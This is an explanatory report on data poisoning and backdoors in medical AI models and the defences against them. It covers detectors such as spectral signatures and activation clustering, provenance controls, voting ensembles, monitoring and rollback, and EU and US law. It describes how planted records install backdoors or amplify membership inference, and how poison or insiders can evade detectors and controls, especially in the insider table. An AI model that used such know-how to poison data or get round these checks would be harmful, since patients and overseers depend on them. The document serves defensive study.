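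The number of poisoned records does matter when the attacker wants to change a test's result, as in PoisonM. As with the 35-patient cohort, the guarantee weakens with every record, so k planted records can multiply a probability by up to e^(kε), ignoring δ. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members as members on clean data. With ε = 0.1, ten planted records could raise that to at most 2.7 percent and twenty to 7.4 percent, but with 47 the limit exceeds 100 percent and is no longer useful. With ε = 1, this happens with only five records. Private training can therefore protect patients even when an attacker plants many false records, but a few may be enough to remove its protection for an accused vendor.

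Chen and colleagues tested private training with ε of about 3 on photographs. For one network, poisoning with wrong labels raised the attack's average AUROC from 0.60 to 0.93, and private training reduced it to 0.53. But private training also lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy from 85 to 71 percent. An ordinary penalty on large weights reduced the AUROC to 0.52 and kept accuracy at 81 percent on the poisoned data, although it offers no guarantee against a better attack.

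Instead of differential privacy, Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler method that limits how much any one record can contribute to the training loss. A moderate limit made extra false copies counterproductive, though the ordinary membership attack still worked. A much stricter limit made the ordinary attack little better than guessing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 percent, and poisoning could still make the attack up to three times as effective.

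Differential privacy gives no guarantee against ordinary property inference or, as Chase and colleagues point out, against their attack. It does offer partial protection when the attacker is trying to detect the presence of a very small group. If only one patient in the data has a certain disease, detecting the disease means detecting that patient, so differential privacy's limit for a single record applies.

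## Can poisoned data be detected, or its effect contained?

Corrupted advice and enlarged leaks both begin with false records. The obvious defence is to find those records before they do harm, but this is difficult because they are rare. Suppose a million training images include 250 poisoned ones, as in the pneumonia scenario, and a detector flags 90 percent of the poisoned images and 1 percent of the genuine ones. It would flag 225 poisoned images and about 10,000 genuine ones, so only about 2.2 percent of the flagged images would be poisoned. A specialist who spent two minutes on each flagged image would need about 340 hours to review them all.

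The detector is still useful, because someone who checked 10,000 images at random would expect to find only two or three poisoned ones. The developers could also delete every flagged image without checking it. That would leave 25 poisoned images, perhaps too few to plant a backdoor, and would remove only 1 percent of the genuine data. But detectors flag unusual records, so false alarms are more common among patients with rare diseases. If the detector flagged 400 of the collection's 500 images of a rare tumour, deleting them could harm those patients as much as an attack would.

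### Controls before training

A record's provenance is the history of where it came from and who changed it. With signed provenance, the device or account that creates a record uses a secret key to compute a code from the contents, and attaches that code to the record. Others can check the code but not forge it. If an analyst later changes a warfarin dose from 24 to 40 mg, the code no longer matches. But if a nurse enters 40 mg in the first place, the system signs the false value, and it passes every later signature check. An investigator can still use the signature to identify the account it came from.

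Separation of duties means nobody controls two steps that are supposed to check each other. For example, the analyst who prepares the training data should not also choose the validation records. Two-person approval requires a colleague to accept records before they enter the training set. This achieves little unless the colleague can see independent evidence, such as the laboratory's own copy of a result, because someone who sees only "40 mg" on a screen has no reason to object.

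Checking every record against its source takes a lot of work, but checking a sample can be enough. If an insider contributed 10,000 records and falsified 250, comparing 100 randomly chosen records with their sources gives a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false value. One mismatch could be an honest mistake, but several in the same direction would justify checking the rest.

Developers can also limit how much of the data one person supplies. A limit of 1 percent would make it hard to shift everyone's warfarin dose, and it allows one person only 50 examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000. But in a collection of a million images, it allows one person 10,000, which is 40 times as many as the pneumonia attacker uses. A large collection therefore needs separate limits for each label and patient group, which may be impossible if one specialist sees all the patients with a rare disease.

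Abtahi and colleagues recommend tracking the provenance of transplant records and purchased models, and auditing fine-tuning data. They did not measure how much poison these controls would stop.

### Spectral signatures

Two well-known detectors examine how a trained network represents the records, because the records themselves vary too much for a small trigger to stand out. A network learns to amplify the trigger, which is a reliable clue to the false label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this in five steps:

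1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, take the network's internal representation of every image (a list of numbers from one of its later layers) and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these lists vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

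For example, a label might have 95 genuine images and 5 poisoned ones. In one direction, the genuine images centre on 0 and the poisoned ones on 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. The poison raises the variance in that direction to about 7.8, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the method picks out that direction. The average of all 100 images along it is 0.6, so a typical poisoned image scores about 130 and a typical genuine one about 1.

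If the same five poisoned images were among 1,000, the variance would be only 1.7. If the genuine images had a variance of 2 in some other direction, the method would use that direction instead and miss the poison. A larger dataset can therefore make poisoned images harder to find, even if the number needed for a backdoor doesn't grow with the dataset.

Tran and colleagues prove that the spectral signatures method works if the squared distance between the centres of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² limits the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share of the examples with a given label. For a share of 5 percent, the guarantee requires the centres to be about 11 standard deviations apart. Abtahi and colleagues list spectral signatures among the main defences for their pneumonia detector. If 250 of 500,000 images with the same label were poisoned, the guarantee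 would require a distance of about 110 standard deviations. The method might work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The original experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 250 poisoned images in one class, the network misclassified about 90 percent of triggered images. The method often removed all the poisoned images, and the retrained network misclassified triggered images about as rarely as one trained on clean data.

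Like TRIM, the method requires the defender to assume a limit on the number of false records. It removes 1.5 times that many records from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it would discard 3,750 of the 50,000 photographs, at least 3,500 of them genuine.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a poisoned network gives triggered and ordinary images the same label for different reasons. They train the network and record the activity of its last hidden layer for each training example. For each label, they compress each example's activity to a few numbers and use k-means to divide the examples into two clusters. K-means assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average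 of its examples, and repeats.

K-means produces two clusters even if the data are clean, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- *Size.* In their experiments, clean labels split roughly in half, while poison formed a smaller cluster.
- *Separation.* The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data, and a high score suggests poison.
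- *Retraining.* The defender trains a network without the suspicious cluster and asks it to label the removed examples. If it mostly gives them one other label, they are probably poison, and that label shows what they really are.

Chen and colleagues' clustering method put over 99 percent of the poison in a different cluster from the genuine examples when tested on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Medical labels may be harder, because genuine images could also form a small, separate cluster, for example if a tenth of the pneumonia images came from portable machines. Chen and colleagues report that their method copes with labels that contain several natural groups. However, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found many clean sets that looked more suspicious than sets with backdoored images, although those backdoors arose in ordinary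 training, not from planted poison.

Poison that resembles genuine data can defeat both detectors. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and gave the detector the label to examine. The detector caught none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half in one, while flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel, can leave poisoned and clean images poorly separated. But Tran and colleagues also used single-pixel triggers, so the trigger's size cannot be the only factor.

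### A combined detector for chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, September 2026) combines the two methods. Each image's score gives equal weight to its spectral rank within its label and a yes-or-no flag from clustering. Clustering flags the images in the smaller cluster only if that cluster holds no more than 35 percent of the label's images.

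The test used 4,708 chest X-rays, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The trigger was a bright square three pixels wide, and every poisoned image had a false label. Tamang trained five networks at each poisoning rate, including zero. In the table below, AUROC measures how well the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones. The values in the second column follow from the number of images with the target label.

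| Data and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target label | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poison found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs, 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs, 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
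| Photographs, 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The attack on the X-rays needed only about 47 poisoned images to succeed 98.9 percent of the time, which supports the view that small medical datasets are easy to backdoor. The detectors found nearly all of these images, but the trigger was conspicuous.

Flagging only the images that both clustering and spectral signatures picked out worked better than spectral signatures alone, except in the last row of the table. Tamang did not show that this combination beat clustering alone. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, clustering found all of them with no false alarms, while the combination found only 145.

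Both detectors failed when half the images with the target label were poisoned. Clustering probably failed because of its 35 percent limit. Tamang has no explanation for the failure of spectral signatures, but the earlier example suggests one. If 50 images centre on 0 and 50 on 12, the average is 6 and both groups are equally far from it, so the scores do not separate them. Simply counting the images with each label would have exposed this attack, because the poisoning doubled the number with the target label from 5,000 to 10,000.

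The results on clean data again raise the problem of false alarms. Clustering flagged none of the 4,708 clean X-rays, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.06 percent, or roughly 600 false alarms per million images. On clean photographs, three of the five networks produced no false alarms, while the other two produced 1,731 and 1,499, at least 3 percent of the collection. Tamang could not explain the difference. A hospital could train several networks and first investigate the images that all of them flag.

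### Splitting the data among voting models

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned data that goes undetected. Developers can divide the training records into 50 groups with no overlap, train a model on each group, and take a majority vote. An added record enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. A random forest also uses voting, but its trees share records, so one added record can change several votes.

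Suppose 38 models predict "pneumonia" and 12 predict "healthy". Changing one vote reduces the lead of 26 by two. After 12 changes the result would still be 26 to 24, and a thirteenth would produce a tie. The hospital can therefore certify that removing any 12 records an attacker may have added would not change this patient's result. In general, the number of records the certificate covers is the largest whole number below half the lead. If the attacker can also alter records so that they move between groups, each alteration can affect two models, and the certificate covers only six alterations.

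This guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the records. It means only that the poisoned records did not determine the result of the vote, so a diagnosis of pneumonia could still be wrong.

Splitting the data among many models leaves each with less to learn from. Tolerating 250 added records takes at least 501 models, even if the vote is unanimous. A collection of a million images would give each model about 2,000, which might be enough for a common disease. A hospital with 5,000 examples would have about ten for each model. Certificates would also be weaker for patients with rare diseases, because models trained on few similar cases are less likely to agree.

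Putting all the records one person supplies in the same group is more efficient, because an insider would then control only one vote in 50, however many records they falsified. Robust aggregation limits one hospital's influence on a shared model in a similar way. The method depends on knowing reliably who supplied each record, and an analyst who can edit all 50 groups could still change every vote.

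### Monitoring the model in use

After deployment, a hospital can look for unexpected errors in each group of patients. Suppose it scans 2,000 people from one group each year, and the model and the radiologist normally disagree on 4 percent of the scans, or 80. If a backdoor makes the model miss another 30 cases a year, the disagreements rise to 110. That would stand out, because the yearly number normally has a standard deviation of about 9. In a single month, the attack adds 2.5 disagreements to an expected 6.7, too few to distinguish from chance.

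The excess would reach three standard deviations after about nine months, within the 6 to 12 months Abtahi and colleagues estimate for their pneumonia scenario, though other plausible numbers would give a different result. In a group one-tenth the size, with one-tenth as many missed cases, the excess would take nearly eight years to reach that threshold. A hospital could investigate at two standard deviations instead, but checking 100 groups every month would then produce two or three false alarms a month.

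The calculation also assumes that radiologists read the scans independently. If they tend to accept the model's answer, the missed cases produce no disagreements, and the hospital learns of them only when patients return with worse disease.

Comparing the new model with an older version avoids that problem. The hospital runs both on current patients and looks for groups whose results have changed. It uses current patients because an old test set may contain nobody with the trigger. But results also change when a model improves, and an insider who has been adding false records for years may have poisoned both versions.

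Fixed limits on a model's output can contain some of the damage. Abtahi and colleagues cite Dynasmile, an orthodontic system that turns a video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. Software could check these and reject an anatomically impossible result. Neither such limits nor the knowledge-graph filter for language models would stop a warfarin dose that was 25 percent too high.

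### Can clinicians find poison in models' disagreements?

MEDLEY extends the comparison to many models. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane designed it to show clinicians where diagnostic models disagree instead of averaging their answers (*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). The 2026 study of hospital attacks proposes using it to detect poisoning. The hospital would first record how often its models normally disagree. Clinicians would then investigate when disagreement rose in one demographic group, increased suddenly, or became concentrated on one kind of decision. They would suspect one vendor's model if it disagreed with all the others, but a change in medical practice would be the likelier explanation if all the current models disagreed with older versions.

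This method is unvalidated. Abtahi and colleagues give no detection rate for it, and they do not say how many alerts it would produce or how many of those would be false.

The original demonstration of MEDLEY gave 12 invented cases to more than 30 language models and did not include a poisoning attack. Agreement on the main diagnosis ranged from 48 to 95 percent, and the models proposed an average of 8.5 different diagnoses per case. In one case of kidney disease, they proposed 58 alternatives. MEDLEY classes a diagnosis as a minority view if fewer than 10 percent of models suggest it. A false diagnosis suggested by only one poisoned model among 30 would have about 3 percent support, so it would appear alongside legitimate suggestions of rare diseases. Clinicians could recognise the poisoning only from a pattern across many patients.

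The models must also have learned from different data. If three models each had an independent 5 percent chance of being poisoned, the chance that two or more were poisoned would be 0.7 percent. If all three had trained on the same public collection, one attack could poison them all, and their agreement would make the false answer look more reliable. A hospital may struggle to find out whether its models were trained on the same data. Abtahi and colleagues had to infer their 30 models' characteristics from facts such as size, release date and country. Country was a poor guide, since European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever less often than American ones.

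Clinicians' time is another limit. If two models disagreed on 4 percent of 100,000 scans a year, spending five minutes on each disagreement would take 333 hours, and adding models would usually produce more disagreements. Looking for patterns in the disagreements instead of reviewing each case would reduce the work. In 2025, Abtahi and colleagues warned that showing clinicians many outputs at once might impair their decisions, and suggested running the full set of models only on complex cases. That would save time but leave routine cases unmonitored, including any scan that a backdoored model classifies as healthy with high confidence.

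### Going back to a clean model

The fastest response to suspected poisoning is to restore a model trained before the first false record was added. A hospital that retrains every three months and takes nine months to notice an attack may need to go back three or four versions. It should also keep the training data for each version so it can remove the false records and train again. If it uses several models that vote, each trained on a separate group of records, it would need to retrain only those whose groups contained false records.

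Some methods try to remove a backdoor without full retraining. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier technique that deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the network. The deleted neurons may be ones that respond only to the trigger. Chen and colleagues object that the technique makes the model less accurate and needs a trusted dataset. Further training on clean data alone can be slow to remove a backdoor, as it was for Souly and colleagues' German-language backdoor.

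If the developers can find the false records, they could correct the labels and continue training. In the dosing model 20 + 10x − 40t, ordinary patients provide no examples with t = 1, but the attacker's record does. Correcting its dose from 0 to 40 mg therefore lets training move the weight on t towards zero. If there were many such records and the developers corrected only half, the weight would settle near −20. A neural network may respond less predictably, so the developers would need to test the repaired model with the trigger.

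### Insiders who know the defences or run them

In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi says no single defence solves the problem and recommends several layers. Layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Two detectors that each miss 10 percent of poison would together miss only 1 percent if their failures were independent. In Tamang's test, however, both detectors failed on the same attack.

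An insider who knows how a defence works is a different problem from one who can switch it off:

| Defence | Insider who knows it | Insider who administers it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Can still enter a false value at the start | Can sign altered records if they hold the keys |
| Random checks against the source | Cannot predict which records to protect | Can choose the sample |
| Spectral signatures and clustering | May be able to make poison resemble genuine data | Can change the threshold or dismiss alarms |
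| Voting models | Cannot exceed the certificate | Can edit every group or replace the vote |
| Subgroup monitoring | Can target a small or unmonitored group | Can redefine the groups |
| Saved older versions | Can start early and poison slowly | Can delete or replace the clean copies |

Random checks and voting models hold up best against an attacker who knows how the defence works, because they don't depend on recognising what poisoned data looks like. The two detectors do depend on this, and Tamang did not test attacks designed to avoid them.

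None of the six methods works against an administrator who has sole control of it, so separating duties matters more than choosing a detector. The person who prepares the data should not hold the signing keys, set the alarm thresholds or keep the only backup. In a small hospital, one engineer may do all of these jobs. An outside auditor would then need a separate copy of the original records, made before the engineer could change them.

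## What do laws and regulators require?

Checking and monitoring training data takes money and staff time, so hospitals and lenders are more likely to do it if the law requires it. The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name in a binding provision, while US rules for hospitals and medical devices cover it only through general duties, with the details left to guidance.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company or institution that develops it. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, or because it is covered by a product safety law listed in Annex I. Those laws include the ones on medical devices, so a diagnostic image reader is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

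According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for managing training, validation and test data, including attention to where the data came from. It also requires the data to be representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The explanatory note in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* applies the same standard to labels.

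This standard covers deliberate errors as well as honest ones, but a careful attacker could easily stay within it. In the pneumonia scenario, 250 false images among a million give an error rate of 0.025 percent. Expert radiologists disagree on 3 to 5 percent of cases, so a provider could reasonably describe the poisoned dataset as unusually clean.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data (data poisoning), tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and confidentiality attacks. An explanatory note reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model.

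The Article does not set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test, so Abtahi and colleagues are right that the Act does not specifically require adversarial testing of medical AI. But a provider that took no measures against poisoning would find it hard to show that none were appropriate.

Article 15 is less clear about insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A hospital technician is arguably a third party to the vendor and has no authority to falsify scans, but the vendor's own engineer is not a third party. The sentence on data poisoning is not limited to third parties, so a provider would be unwise to assume that it excludes employees.

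### When the EU duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

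Many models will stay outside the rules after those dates. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a diagnostic model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Routine retraining on new records may not count as such a change, even though it gives an insider a new chance to poison the model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

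The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 10 and 15, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Abtahi and colleagues found no specific requirement for adversarial testing in EU medical device law either, so before limiting these requirements for medical devices, the Commission would have to explain how that law's general security rules protect patients from poisoning equally well.

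Another provision helps hospitals that change a purchased system enough to become its legal provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This partly removes the contractual barriers that Abtahi and colleagues describe. However, the provision does not help a hospital that uses a model exactly as sold, and a vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

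### US device law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that can connect to the internet. Their makers must monitor them for vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and list the software components. The section does not mention training data, and a list of software components would not reveal 250 false scans in that data.

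The FDA's guidance is more specific, but manufacturers do not have to follow it. The agency's June 2025 guidance on device cybersecurity recommends threat modelling and security testing. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model inversion and data leakage among the threats manufacturers should consider.

Abtahi and colleagues object that the FDA's approach focuses on declining performance rather than attacks. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, for example, a manufacturer agrees with the FDA in advance how it will update a model and what performance the new version must reach. A backdoored model could meet those targets, because a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary patients.

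The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Software that advises health professionals is exempt if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice. A published warfarin equation might qualify because a physician can check the arithmetic, although the physician cannot tell from the equation whether the records used to derive it were true.

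### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers US health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Its Security Rule requires them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient records. They must analyse risks, give each user a unique identifier, log system activity, review the logs regularly, and protect data from improper alteration.

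These duties apply to insiders as well as outsiders. A technician who changes a warfarin dose from 24 to 40 mg has improperly altered a record, and a hospital whose staff share one login has broken the rule that would help it identify who made the change. But the rule does not require anyone to test how altered records affect a model.

The HIPAA Security Rule also stops applying to data once a hospital has properly de-identified it. In the warfarin example, the clinic removes the patient's name and other identifiers before sending her row to the consortium, so HIPAA no longer requires anyone to protect that row from alteration. An analyst at the consortium could then falsify thousands of rows without violating the Security Rule, though this might break a contract or another law.

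HIPAA still protects patient data moved into an AI project if the data identify patients. In a January 2025 proposal to strengthen the HIPAA Security Rule, the US health department stated that HIPAA covers identifiable patient information in training data and prediction models that a hospital maintains for its regulated work.

### Guidance without legal force

Two other official documents describe poisoning in more detail, but both are voluntary. One is the 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute, the source of several definitions used here. The other is *AI Data Security*, a May 2025 information sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The information sheet recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures and checksums to detect changes.

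Tamang describes November 2025 guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, a coalition of more than 400 health care organisations. The guidance identifies model poisoning and data corruption as threats to AI-enabled medical devices that need their own defences and incident response plans. Tamang contrasts it with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which directs federal agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools but does not mention data poisoning.

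A hospital can make such guidance binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract. For example, the contract could require signed training data and notice of any suspected poisoning.

### When is a trained model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. If a trained model counts as such information, a hospital needs a legal basis to share it and must protect it much as it protects patient records. The GDPR does not restrict the distribution of an anonymous model.

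The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract information about people in the training data from the model itself or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, through queries. The assessment must cover every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

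The answer therefore depends largely on inference attacks. The Board says developers should test for attacks including membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction, but it gives no number for an acceptable risk. A regulator might consider a leak as slight as the one from the clinical model Llemr insignificant on average, but should still ask whether a few unusual patients are much easier to detect.

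Differential privacy with a small ε is stronger evidence of anonymity than a list of failed attacks, because a failed attack proves little. If other institutions contribute records, developers should also test with poisoned data, since a few mislabelled copies of a patient's record can make it far easier to detect that the record was in the training data. If they leave out this test, they could wrongly classify a model as anonymous.

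The warfarin attack relied mostly on a relationship between dose and genotype that holds for everyone. The Board's test concerns people whose data trained the model, so this relationship would not by itself make the model personal data. But an insurer that used the model to infer a named patient's genotype would create new personal data about that patient, and the GDPR would apply to the insurer.

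A later ruling suggests that the answer may also depend on who holds the model. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case was about comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, not AI. If courts apply the same reasoning to models, a model could be personal data for a hospital that holds the patients' records but anonymous for a buyer that cannot identify them.

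Courts in copyright cases have also disagreed about whether models contain their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which users could retrieve with simple prompts. The same month, the High Court in London found that an image model's weights did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. Neither ruling decides how privacy law treats a medical model.

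### Do privacy laws shield poisoners?

Abtahi and colleagues describe a "privacy regulation paradox", in which HIPAA and the GDPR protect patients but also make some attacks harder to detect. Detecting hundreds of staged patient visits, for example, requires comparing many patients' records. They argue that privacy law restricts this comparison unless the hospital has consent or a clear legal basis, and that the hospital may need the comparison to establish that basis. They also report that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

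The same paper concedes that both laws permit processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests, and it describes the difficulties as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". The provisions support this weaker claim.

Under HIPAA, a hospital may use identifiable records for its own health care operations without asking patients. These operations include quality assessment, auditing, and detecting fraud and abuse, so they very probably cover a search for falsified training data. Abtahi and colleagues mention ethics board approval and de-identification, but these are mainly conditions for research. The hospital must limit the search to the information it needs, but it may search many patients' records at once.

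The GDPR demands more justification, because a hospital needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9 for health data, which are especially sensitive. The law's explanatory notes recognise preventing fraud and protecting information systems as legitimate interests. Public hospitals cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, but they may be able to rely on a public task or legal obligation. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data and regularly test their security measures.

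Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, and explicit consent is only one of its exceptions. Abtahi and colleagues also cite this Article, but as requiring explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with such effects. Software that flags 50 suspicious records for an employee to examine has not made a solely automated decision of this kind about any patient.

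| What a hospital might do | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Review which employees changed records | Requires regular review | Supports it as a security measure, within limits on monitoring staff |
| Compare records across its own patients | Permits it for health care operations | Permits it with a legal basis and a health-data exception |
| Send identifiable records to another hospital to investigate | Permits it mainly for patients the two have in common | Requires a justification for the transfer |
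| Let software alone refuse a suspicious patient | Does not regulate the refusal | Generally prohibits it, with narrow exceptions |

The last row matters because Abtahi and colleagues also cite laws against discrimination and laws that guarantee emergency care. These laws restrict a hospital's power to turn away people it suspects of staging visits. But the hospital can treat everyone and still keep doubtful records out of the training data until someone has checked them. It would need to make sure this didn't exclude too many genuine patients' records from any one group.

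Article 4a, added to the AI Act in 2026, also allows providers and users of AI systems, including European hospitals, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could harm health or cause discrimination. Such a check could reveal that a poisoned pneumonia detector was missing cases in one ethnic group before anyone suspected an attack. This permission already applies, unlike Articles 10 and 15.

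Two of Article 4a's strict conditions, however, could hinder an investigation. The hospital may not pass the sensitive data to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. If it corrected the bias without considering poisoning, it might delete evidence that an investigator would need later. The conditions cover only data processed under this permission, so the hospital could still keep the original medical records for patient care.

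The argument that privacy law helps attackers is strongest when several hospitals train a model together. Each hospital may see only a few suspicious records, and the other hospitals may have no right to examine them. De-identification makes the records even harder to check if nobody can trace a row back to its chart. But HIPAA allows a hospital to attach a code to each de-identified record and keep the key, and the GDPR allows a similar arrangement. The consortium's coordinator could then ask the hospital that supplied a suspicious warfarin dose to check it, without learning the patient's name. If that hospital were dishonest, an independent auditor would have to make the check.

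Nobody has measured how much time privacy rules add to an investigation. Abtahi and colleagues give an expert estimate of a 12 to 24 month delay for models trained through the European Health Data Space. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that will put the data space into operation. Those measures could require participating institutions to keep such codes and answer each other's questions about suspicious records.
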